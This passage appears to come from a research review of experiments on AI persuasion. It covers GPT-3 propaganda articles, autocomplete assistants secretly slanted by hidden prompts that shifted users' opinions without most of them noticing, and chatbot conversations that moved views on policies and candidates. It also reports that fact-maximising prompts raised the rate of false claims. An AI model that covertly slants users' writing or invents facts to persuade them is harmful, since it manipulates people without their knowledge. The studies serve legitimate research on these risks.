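CSET had expected GPT-3 to work best when a person chose among its outputs. The evidence for this is mixed and depends on what the person does.

Two of Goldstein and colleagues' 18 GPT-3 articles did not make the intended claim. Excluding those two raised agreement from 43.5% to 45.6%, which was no longer significantly below the 47.4% for the original propaganda. When the researchers instead corrected the English in the example articles and stated the claim plainly, agreement rose to 46.4%.

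Agreement was highest, at 52.7%, when Goldstein and colleagues improved the input to GPT-3 and counted only the best of the three articles on each topic. They suggest from this that a propagandist with GPT-3 could outdo the original articles. But they picked the best articles using readers' answers from the same experiment. Even if all three articles on a topic were equally persuasive, one would come out ahead by luck, so 52.7% is probably too high. A propagandist would also have to find the best article before publishing it, either by guessing or by paying for a test.

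The people who chose messages in Bai and colleagues' study had to guess which ones would persuade. Across the two experiments, the messages they chose were 0.94 points more persuasive than GPT-3's messages in general, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88. If it is real, that gain is large relative to effects of two to four points, but it just misses statistical significance. Earlier research had found that laypeople are poor at predicting which political messages will persuade, which would explain why choosing did not help more.

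### How readers saw the authors

In the assault weapons experiment, run in December 2022, Bai and colleagues asked readers who had most likely written the message. Of those who had read a GPT-3 message, 94.4% chose some kind of human author, compared with 94.7% of those who had read a message by a person. At the time, most readers had little experience of machine-written text.

They nonetheless rated the author of a GPT-3 message, on scales from 0 to 100, as better informed (by 3.6 points), more logical (3.5) and less angry (7.3) than the author of a human one, and as using less vivid storytelling (9.4). The texts differed in similar ways. GPT-3 used longer words and a more analytical style, and wrote "we" more often than people did. It almost never wrote "I", while people drew on their own experience.

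Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have persuaded through facts, logic and a calm tone, and the human writers through originality. They rightly advise caution about this explanation. Readers rated the author after giving their opinion of the policy, so those who were persuaded may have thought the author well informed because the message had convinced them.

In *Working With AI to Persuade*, Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 write messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination. According to Bai and colleagues, work of this kind measured how persuasive people thought the messages were, for example by asking whether a message gave them an important reason to get the vaccine. Such ratings often correlate with attitude change, but a message can be rated higher without changing more minds. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about whether GPT-3's messages persuade people.

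### Arguments against people's most important views

Bai and colleagues chose the policies, so many of their participants may not have cared much about them. People who do care might become more convinced of their own view in response to an opposing argument, an effect political scientists call attitude polarization, or backfire. Taber and Lodge reported it in 2006, but several large studies since then have failed to find it. Those studies mostly used issues in the national news, so a defender of the theory could argue that they didn't test the issues each participant cared about most.

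Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, used GPT-3 to answer this objection. They asked people to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. During the survey, GPT-3 turned each answer into a statement the person could rate and wrote arguments against it. The answers covered 66 topics, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of them. In the first experiment, people rated their certainty about their position at 97 out of 100 on average.

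The first two experiments, in autumn 2022, used one-sentence arguments. Some participants saw four against their view, some saw four in favour, and some saw two of each. Those who saw opposing arguments resisted them, dismissing them more often and spending longer on them, but did not become more extreme or more certain than those who saw only supporting arguments. In some comparisons they became slightly less certain.

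In the third experiment, GPT-3 wrote a full paragraph that disagreed strongly but politely. People who read it rated their agreement with their own position 0.51 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people who read an unrelated text. This equals about 8.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or a *d* of 0.26. Their certainty did not change.

But the scale made backfire hard to detect, because most people already scored at the top and could only move down. For the last two experiments, in October 2023, Velez and Liu developed two measures that left more room to move up. One measured how willing people were to defend their position in situations such as a public interview, and the other measured how willing they were to make sacrifices for it. They also had the model write hostile arguments against what the person had said. For instance, a participant who wanted free public universities read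 that it was time to stop expecting handouts.

The table shows the effects in scale points. A plus sign means that people became more committed to their original view.

| Argument | Willing to defend the position | Willing to bear costs for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, fourth experiment | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Hostile, fifth experiment | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.20 |
| Polite, fifth experiment | −0.22 | +0.09 (not significant) |

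Velez and Liu conclude that backfire happens, but only when arguments are hostile. Their results for polite arguments support the view that people can hear a civil case against a cherished belief without coming to hold it more strongly. The evidence that hostility causes backfire is weaker. Hostile arguments backfired on both measures in the fourth experiment but on only one in the fifth. On that measure, the estimate for the polite argument was also in the direction of backfire, at +0.09 compared with +0.20 for the hostile argument, and the difference is small given a standard error of about 0.07 for each.

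The wording of the instruction evidently matters for persuasion. In the fifth experiment, the same kind of model was asked for polite arguments and for hostile ones, with no other difference between the two sets. Only the polite arguments made people less willing to defend their position.

### What "as persuasive as laypeople" means

The finding that GPT-3 matched ordinary people rests on Bai and colleagues' first two experiments, which tested a narrow task. The human writers were amateurs recruited online, and they wrote a short text for a stranger. A political consultant might have done better. The same amateurs might also have done better in conversation with someone they knew, where they could have answered objections. GPT-3's messages were also longer, averaging 285 words compared with 242 for the assault weapons ban, which may have made them more or less persuasive.

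Bai and colleagues didn't question the readers again later, so one kind of message may have had a longer-lasting effect than the other. The readers were also unusually attentive, since they were paid to take part, saw no opposing message, and were removed if they failed an attention check. A voter who receives the same text in a leaflet may throw it away unread. Real campaigns usually have small effects or none, so matching a human message in a survey doesn't mean that GPT-3 could have swung an election.

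The experiments show that a cheap, general-purpose model could replace amateur writers with no measurable loss of persuasiveness. This fits CSET's forecast that the main change would be in the number of messages. A campaign that had relied on volunteers could now generate hundreds of versions of an argument in an afternoon, though it would still have to get people to read them.

These results all come from an early generation of models. Later chatbots, given only a basic prompt, moved people by more than eight points in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, but they did so in conversation. Single messages improved more slowly. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, GPT-4's messages rivalled those of human experts. But *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) found that making models larger would add little more,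 because the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. GPT-3 had already done both in 16 of its 18 propaganda articles.

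## Writing with a slanted AI assistant, 2022 to 2026

Participants in Bai and colleagues' study read finished messages. A model can also suggest words while people write, as autocomplete does in email programs and word processors. If the suggestions consistently favor one side of an issue, the writer may end up arguing for that side. Jakesch and colleagues tested whether such suggestions change what people think as well as what they write.

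### The social media experiment

The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post on an imitation of the discussion site Reddit. Replies had to be at least five sentences long and say whether social media is good for society, a topic on which people's views are mixed but seldom firm. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. A control group of 507 wrote without an assistant, 508 wrote with one that argued social media is good for society, and 491 wrote with one that argued it is bad.

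When a writer stopped typing for about a second and a half, a suggestion of at least two sentences began to appear letter by letter. Writers could accept it one word at a time, ask for a different one or keep typing.

The team slanted the suggestions by prompting GPT-3. Each time the software requested a continuation, it placed an instruction, hidden from the writer, to explain one side of the question before the writer's text. This instruction stopped working when a writer argued strongly for the other side, because after several sentences against social media, the most likely next sentence is another one against it. So the team had the software add a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Judges found that, with both instructions, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side, as did 62% of its completions of sentences the writer had begun.

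Jakesch and colleagues also tried to give the model an opinion by fine-tuning it, but the fine-tuned versions did not consistently take the intended side. They mention this in only one sentence, so it is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

The assistants clearly affected the posts, which separate judges labelled sentence by sentence. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Writers with the optimistic assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and writers with the pessimistic one were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they probably compare odds rather than probabilities. Doubling the odds would raise the 28% to about 44%, not 56%.

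Participants' opinions shifted less than their posts did. In the survey afterwards, 45% of those with the optimistic assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (*d* = 0.22). The pessimistic assistant shifted opinions the other way (*d* = 0.19). If the standard deviation were 25 points on a 0-to-100 scale, either shift would be about 5 points, somewhat more than the two to four points by which GPT-3's finished messages moved Bai and colleagues' readers. This comparison is rough because the topics and questions differed.

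### What people accepted and what they noticed

Some paid participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. Posts written in less than 160 seconds leaned further towards the model's side than posts that took four to six minutes, but the slower posts still leaned that way (*d* = 0.34).

Most people did most of the writing themselves. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences alone, wrote 25% with the model and accepted 11.5% whole from it. About one in four accepted nothing from the model, while one in ten let it write more than three quarters of the post.

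Most participants did not notice the slant. Among those who agreed with the model's side, 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed, 30% thought so, and more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. When the researchers asked participants the purpose of the study, about 14% mentioned the assistant's possible effect on opinions, so few can have changed their answers to please the researchers.

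The comparisons between people who agreed with the model and people who didn't are weak because people recalled their earlier opinion only after the assistant had influenced them. Someone the assistant persuaded may remember having agreed all along. The analysis would then count that person as an existing supporter who accepted many suggestions, which would exaggerate how much more readily supporters accepted them. The study also can't show whether the assistant changed opponents' minds or mostly strengthened the views of people who already leaned its way. The main result doesn't depend on recalled opinions, because it compares randomly assigned groups.

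### Information, social pressure or behaviour

Jakesch and colleagues discuss three ways the assistant could have changed opinions. One is by giving people new information, such as a harm of cyberbullying that they might have overlooked. The team doubts that this explains everything. Convincing arguments should have a growing effect as they accumulate, as other researchers had observed with human co-writers, but these posts leaned towards the model's side from the first sentence.

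That objection is weaker than it looks, because a writer can accept a first sentence that leans the model's way without changing their mind. The posts are therefore a poor guide to when opinions moved. The team also points out that most people were unaware of any influence, which suggests they were not just consciously weighing new facts. But a person can learn something from a suggestion and still think the source is balanced.

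Social pressure is another possible explanation, since people sometimes treat computers as social partners or defer to them as experts. Most participants considered the assistant knowledgeable, and even among those who disagreed with it, only 15% said it was not. However, the team presented it as a tool rather than a character, and participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

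The remaining explanation is that the assistant changed what people did, which in turn changed their opinions. It interrupted their thinking, made them consider the model's argument and often led them to write it down. They might then have inferred their opinion from their own post, as self-perception theory predicts, or adjusted it to fit what they had written, as dissonance theory predicts. In support, Jakesch and colleagues note that the model strongly influenced people who accepted many suggestions. But people chose how many to accept, and those who already agreed with the model probably accepted more. The assistant had distorted the only record of who already agreed, so the pattern can't show that accepting suggestions changed anyone's mind.

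### Steering the text that people write themselves

In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers studied the process of writing with a slanted assistant. They had 19 people write with one, then interviewed them straight afterwards while replaying the session. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the social media experiment.

The interviewees described interrupting their own thinking to read each suggestion and decide whether they agreed with it. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". People felt in control because they could always reject or delete the text, although they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested.

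According to the logs, writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues calculated that suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds if the control group had received them at every pause. The difference of nearly 40 seconds is a low estimate of the time people spent judging the model's text.

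The suggestions also seem to have influenced what people typed themselves. Bhat and colleagues sorted the text into 20 topics, such as addiction and loneliness. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only text that people had typed themselves. This suggests that writers took up the model's themes and developed them with their own arguments and experiences, which fits self-persuasion.

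Part of this link may run the other way, because the model continues the writer's text, so someone who has started on loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence, and it found that the optimistic and pessimistic assistants pulled the finished posts towards different topics. But those posts include the suggestions that writers accepted, so the comparison can't show how much people's own words changed.

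Writers can take up a topic the model suggests without agreeing with the suggestion. Two interviewees who disliked a suggestion wrote a reply to it. People in the essay and debating experiments generally moved towards the side they argued, so if self-persuasion was at work, these two should have become firmer in their own view.

### More issues, and the same arguments as a list

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help, and another had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing (Dolan, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2026). A third group saw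 a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without the assistant.

People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who wrote without help. That equals up to 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list.

The second experiment added the missing measurement of earlier opinions. The team asked 1,097 people for their views weeks before they wrote, long enough for them to forget their first answers. Each then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, took the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others. People who used it shifted towards its position, while the control group did not shift. The effect is therefore not limited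 to the topic of social media, one political side or the model that Jakesch and colleagues had used.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude from the comparison with the list that the assistant works partly by leading people to put its views into their own writing. The comparison only partly supports this. People saw the list before writing, whereas the suggestions appeared one at a time as they wrote and continued what they had just typed, so they may have read the suggestions more carefully or found them more relevant. The people given the list also went on to write an essay, so they too had a chance to persuade themselves. The result does show that how the arguments are presented matters as well as their content.

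### People who accepted nothing

In the first experiment, roughly 30% of participants with the assistant accepted none of its words. Dolan reports that attitudes shifted even among them. But Williams-Ceci's statement to Dolan that "attitudes shifted even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions" could also mean that the group's average shifted with these people included. If they had not moved at all, the others would have had to move by about 0.7 of a point to produce the average shift of half a point.

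If people who used none of the assistant's suggestions still shifted their views toward the assistant's, the simplest self-persuasion account can't explain why. In that account, people come to believe the model's sentences because they have put them in their own essays. The shift would be especially hard to explain with self-perception theory, because someone who watches themselves pass over one suggestion after another has good reason to conclude that they disagree with the assistant.

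Biased scanning is a better explanation. People who accepted no suggestions still read them and wrote an essay, and the suggestions may have affected which arguments came to mind as they wrote. Bhat and colleagues' analysis of self-typed text also suggests this. Someone can also reject a suggested sentence and then make the same point in their own words, which counts as accepting nothing.

But exposure alone explains the result just as well. People may have changed their minds because they had read arguments for one side, not because they had written anything. Williams-Ceci similarly concluded that exposure may be enough even for people who resist using the suggestions.

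These people also chose not to accept anything, so they aren't a random sample. A plain comparison with the control group would understate how far they moved if most of them opposed the assistant's side from the start, and overstate it if they already had plenty to say in favour of testing. The second experiment's earlier measurements could help because they show where each person began, but people who turn everything down may still respond to arguments differently from people who don't.

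### Why warnings failed

About three quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Williams-Ceci and colleagues therefore expected telling people about the bias to help, as similar warnings had against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some people before the writing task and others straight after it, but neither warning reduced the shift.

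Self-persuasion could explain why the warnings failed. On this account, people warned to distrust the assistant stop seeing an argument as the assistant's once they have worked it into their own essay. Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters knew their sides had been assigned at random, yet their beliefs still shifted. Exposure could also explain the failure, because people who find a suggestion reasonable have little reason to discount it, whatever they have heard about its source.

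Disclosure can help, and it halved the shift in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment. Participants there learned exactly what the chatbot was trying to do, which may work better than telling them a tool is biased. Williams-Ceci suggests showing the warning alongside each suggestion, while the writer is deciding what to do with it. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

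### Conversations that make people think

An assistant that talks with people might also get them to think through its arguments. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, tests whether people hold an attitude longer when they reply to, object to and refine the arguments for it than when they only read those arguments.

In the first study, 632 Americans rated the idea of letting people buy and sell kidneys. Most then had a short exchange with GPT-3.5, which argued in favour in one of four styles and answered up to three replies. The control group wrote a paragraph explaining their view. The second study, with 867 people and GPT-4o, added the topic of free trade and had the chatbot appeal to people's party loyalties. The table shows how much further views moved in the chatbot groups than in the control groups.

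| Time since the conversation | First study (*d*) | Second study (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| One week | 0.26 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Seven weeks | 0.14 (not significant) | not measured |
| Eighteen weeks | 0.13 (not significant) | not measured |

The evidence that the change lasts beyond the first week is weak. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the chatbot groups and the control group after seven or 18 weeks, though only 350 people were left by then, so a small lasting effect is possible. Sheen concludes that the change can last for months, because after 18 weeks the chatbot groups together were still significantly more favourable than at the start (4.27 compared with 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 9), while the control group was not. But a significant change in one group and none in another does not show that the two groups differ significantly.

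It is also unclear whether active thinking caused the change, since no group only read the chatbot's arguments. In the second study, people who remembered the conversation more vividly a week later had moved slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but those who recalled the arguments more accurately had not. If working through the arguments had changed people's minds, accurate memory might be expected to matter more. The control groups' attitudes hardly changed, so explaining one's view in writing does not by itself shift it in any particular direction. Writing seems to shift attitudes only when something pushes it toward one side, such as an assigned position or a slanted assistant.

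*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) did include a group that only read. In the study, 200 Americans wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner would rather not live. Before writing about one dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed text written by the same models. Everyone then wrote their advice and rated how important various values were to them.

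Compared with reading a fixed text, conversation with a live model shifted people's priorities towards personal goals such as success and away from social ones such as duty and care, by a *d* of 0.37 to 0.51. The shift had nearly vanished by the next dilemma. It was a shift in general values, so it can't be compared directly with a change of opinion on a policy. The fixed text only restated points from the dilemma, while the model could raise new ones. The difference could come from what the models said, from the exchange itself, or from the advice people wrote afterwards, which repeated words and ideas from their own conversation.

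### Slant that nobody asked for

The researchers in the autocomplete experiments slanted the assistant on purpose. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of AI-written text that nobody had deliberately slanted. They asked GPT-4o to summarise two events in American history, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. For comparison, they had it write versions with a liberal or a conservative slant, and they took a fourth version from Wikipedia. All the summaries were factually accurate.

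Each of 1,912 Americans read one version of both events and then gave opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Their average opinions, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), were as follows.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, ordinary summary | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
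| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The ordinary summary moved people by a tenth of a point, equivalent to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Karell called the effects "modest" in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, but said they could add up for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment did not test whether the effects add up, since everyone read the summaries only once.

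Because the baseline is a Wikipedia text rather than no text, a gap between GPT-4o and Wikipedia could mean that GPT-4o leans left, that Wikipedia leans right, or both. In a separate check on similar events, such as anti-union protests, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ordinary summaries tended towards a liberal framing, which makes the first explanation more likely. They tested only two events and one model, so other subjects and models may lean differently or not at all.

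These people wrote nothing, so they did not persuade themselves by writing. Reading a slanted text can be enough to change opinions, even when every fact in it is right and nobody set out to persuade. Reading probably also explains part of the shift in the co-writing experiments.

Ordinary assistants don't always push writing towards one side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote about whether money buys happiness, and heavy use of a language model raised the share of essays that took no side by 68.9% compared with writing without one. However, when models edited existing essays on self-driving cars, the essays became more supportive of the cars. These results concern the text, not what the writers thought afterwards. But if people persuade themselves through what they write, an assistant that makes their essays noncommittal should persuade them less than the strongly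 slanted assistants in the autocomplete experiments.

### How to separate writing from reading

None of these experiments varied what people read independently of what they wrote. Researchers could do so by showing some participants suggestions in favour of a policy and others suggestions against it, then randomly assigning people in each group to write for or against it. Opinions should move in different directions depending on which of the two explanations is right.

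| Suggestions | Essay | If only reading matters | If only writing matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | Towards the policy | Towards the policy |
| For | Against | Towards the policy | Away from it |
| Against | For | Away from it | Towards the policy |
| Against | Against | Away from it | Away from it |

The second and third rows show which process is at work. If both are, comparing all four groups shows how much each contributes. The drawback is that participants argue an assigned side, whereas people with a writing assistant usually give their own opinion. In the 2024 replication, being free to refuse the essay made no difference to attitudes, which suggests that this drawback may matter less than older theories would predict.

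A second experiment could stay closer to ordinary use by matching people in threes. The first person writes with a slanted assistant. The second sees the same suggestions, in the same order and at the same pace, but writes about something else. The third sees them while writing on the topic, but can't insert them with a keystroke. Comparing the first two would measure what writing on the topic adds to reading the suggestions. Comparing the first and third would measure what accepting the model's words adds, without letting people choose whether to be in the group that can accept them.

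If writing added a *d* of 0.1 to the effect of reading, such a study would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking participants for their opinions beforehand would reduce this to about 300 per group if the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.9. Asking again some weeks later would provide another test, since the effects of taking an active part lasted longer in the older studies.

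## From single messages to conversation, 2024 to 2026

By 2024, companies had released much better models than GPT-3, and researchers wanted to know whether these were also more persuasive. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic compared how persuasive five of its Claude models were. The models and paid participants wrote arguments of about 250 words on 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and then rated their support again.

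Newer models moved readers further than older models of the same class. The volunteers' arguments still had the largest average effect, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, was not statistically significant. These measurements are rough, because the study had no group that rated the same claims twice without reading an argument. The control group read arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed their answers. But answers about such facts are unlikely to drift between ratings, so this group can't show how far answers on unfamiliar topics would have drifted without an argument.

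Hackenburg and colleagues' 2024 test of 24 models, which found that larger models would be little more persuasive, also used single messages. In a conversation, a model can answer a particular person's objections, which may give better models a larger advantage.

### The design of *Levers*

*Levers* tested conversation on a much larger scale, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They took the first ten positions from YouGov opinion polls. For the other 697, they combined topics from YouGov's website with positions that GPT-4o drafted on subjects such as health and immigration, half liberal and half conservative. They then removed unsuitable ones by hand.

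Participants first answered three questions about a position, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. The software then randomly assigned them to talk to a model, read a fixed message or join the control group. For those who talked to a model, it also picked the model and the persuasion strategy in its prompt. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Afterwards, participants answered the three questions again.

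The software picked each feature separately, so the team could compare prompts across many models, and vice versa. The team also trained some models to persuade. Giving others information about the person added less than half a point on average.

### Conversation compared with a single message

A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more.

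Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Sample size may explain the disagreement, since their smaller study could more easily miss a difference of about three points.

*Levers* shows that conversation works better than a single message, but it doesn't show why. Seven replies usually contain far more text than one 200-word message, so the advantage could come from answering the person's objections or just from saying more.

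When the team questioned people from the first experiment again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

### Eight ways to prompt for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues wrote eight prompts. The basic one only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each asked for a particular approach:

- giving many facts and much evidence
- telling stories
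- drawing out the person's own views before arguing, which campaigners call deep canvassing
- showing that other people agree
- connecting the position to the person's moral values
- using techniques from debates in the British parliament

The eighth described all six and let the model choose.

The facts prompt worked best, with an effect 2.29 points larger than the basic prompt's (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next best added 1.37 points. Deep canvassing and the appeal to moral values did worse than the basic prompt, although human canvassers have changed attitudes on the doorstep with deep canvassing. The poor results may be due more to how models carry out these techniques than to the techniques themselves.

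To find out why the facts prompt worked, the team used GPT-4o to pick out the 466,769 checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Prompts that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim in a conversation. With the facts prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across all conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

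This is good evidence that prompts asking for facts persuade, but weaker evidence that the facts themselves are the cause. The software randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may also make replies longer or more confident. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain.

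### What larger models add

The team measured a model's size by its compute, the amount of calculation that went into its initial training. The relationship with persuasion fitted a simple equation,

*effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute)*

where *a* is a constant. Ten times the compute adds 1.59 points and a hundred times adds about 3.2, while doubling it adds only about half a point. These are modest gains compared with the effect of about 10.6 points that the best models already had.

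The equation fits some models better than others. Ten times the compute added 1.83 points among open models that the team had trained identically for conversation, but 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85) among commercial models, which companies had trained further in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, had effects of 8.62 and 11.76 points, and a direct comparison between them found a gap of 3.50 points. OpenAI's later training of the same model therefore made at least as much difference as a hundredfold increase in compute would.

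### More claims, more errors

The same team had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Of all the claims, 81% scored above 50, which the team counted as accurate.

For the most persuasive models, accuracy fell when the prompt asked for facts.

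| Model | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, facts prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The evidence favours the explanation that a model asked for ever more facts runs out of sound ones, over the explanation that false claims persuade better than true ones. Once Hackenburg and colleagues took the total number of claims into account, the number of false ones did not predict persuasion. David Rand, one of the researchers, also told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

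*Levers* also tested telling a large open model to make information up. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which was not significant. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this test could hardly have detected a benefit from lying. In Anthropic's earlier study, the most persuasive of four prompts let the model invent facts, statistics and sources. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because that prompt also encouraged the model to offer more apparent evidence.

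### Candidates in three elections

*Levers* appeared in Science on the same day that its companion study on elections, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Nature. In three experiments, chatbots argued for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Each conversation lasted three to five rounds.

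In all three countries, people moved towards the candidate they had liked less. In the United States, chatbots that argued for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's supporters towards him, and those that argued for Harris moved Trump's supporters towards her. The shifts were larger than researchers usually find for political advertising. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, similar to the result in *Levers*.

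These voters had probably heard a lot about the candidates already, so the persuasive effect of chatbots isn't limited to obscure policies. They also knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). This makes the shifts more impressive, but it's unclear what would happen in a real campaign. In a commentary quoted there, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai pointed out that the chatbots spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to be truthful.

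### Newer models and campaign adverts

Lin and colleagues took their figures for political advertising from earlier studies, which had different participants and settings. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with an advert directly. In August 2025, some Americans watched a 30-to-60-second video supporting a policy of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, while others discussed the policy with one of four chatbots.

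Compared with the control group, support for the policy was 13.5 percentage points higher after the advert and 20.3 points higher after a conversation. These figures are differences in the share of people who support the policy, so they can't be compared with the attitude-scale points in *Levers*.

On a second issue, a fifteen-dollar minimum wage, the chatbots argued against the policy. A technical fault left the opposing video advert blank, so the researchers took its effect from an earlier survey and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The adjusted effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

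The chatbots did better than the adverts, but people also gave them far more attention. The typical conversation had seven turns, and the chatbot wrote more than 600 words. A campaign can show a short video to people who would never agree to such a conversation.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models, which argued against each person's stated view. In both this experiment and the August one, half the chatbots had a plain instruction to persuade and half had a facts prompt, which in August was the one from *Levers*. The table shows how many percentage points each combination added to the share of people who held the chatbot's view.

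| Model | Plain prompt | Facts prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged over the two prompts, Claude was the most persuasive in both experiments. Grok was the least persuasive in November but about level with GPT-4.1 in August. The facts prompt had no overall advantage. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps Claude and Grok but hurts GPT. The evidence is stronger for GPT, which lost 4.4 points in August and 9.4 in November. The gains for Claude and Grok were less than one point in August, with standard errors of more than one point, and about three points in November, with standard errors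 ranging from two to more than five.

This is puzzling, because the models that gained most from the facts prompt in *Levers* were also OpenAI models. OpenAI's later models may respond differently to that prompt. The topics may also matter, since Chen and colleagues tested two issues and *Levers* tested hundreds.

Lin and colleagues had also found that their chatbots were less persuasive when told not to use facts and evidence. Chen and colleagues reasonably object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. Someone who has to discuss an election without any facts will probably sound evasive, and that alone could make them less convincing.

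Chen and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. People were persuaded more when the chatbot urged them to act, for instance by calling their representative, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt. Citing sources and numbers made almost no difference. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest a next step to someone it is already persuading, so the urging may result from persuasion rather than cause it.

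### Why earlier comparisons with people disagreed

Other studies compared models with propagandists, online workers and debating opponents instead of adverts, and reached conflicting conclusions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven such studies, found by May 2025, with 17,422 participants in total.

Effects are measured in Hedges' *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples. On average, models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is practically nothing. But the results varied much more than chance would explain, with about 76% of the variation reflecting real differences between the studies.

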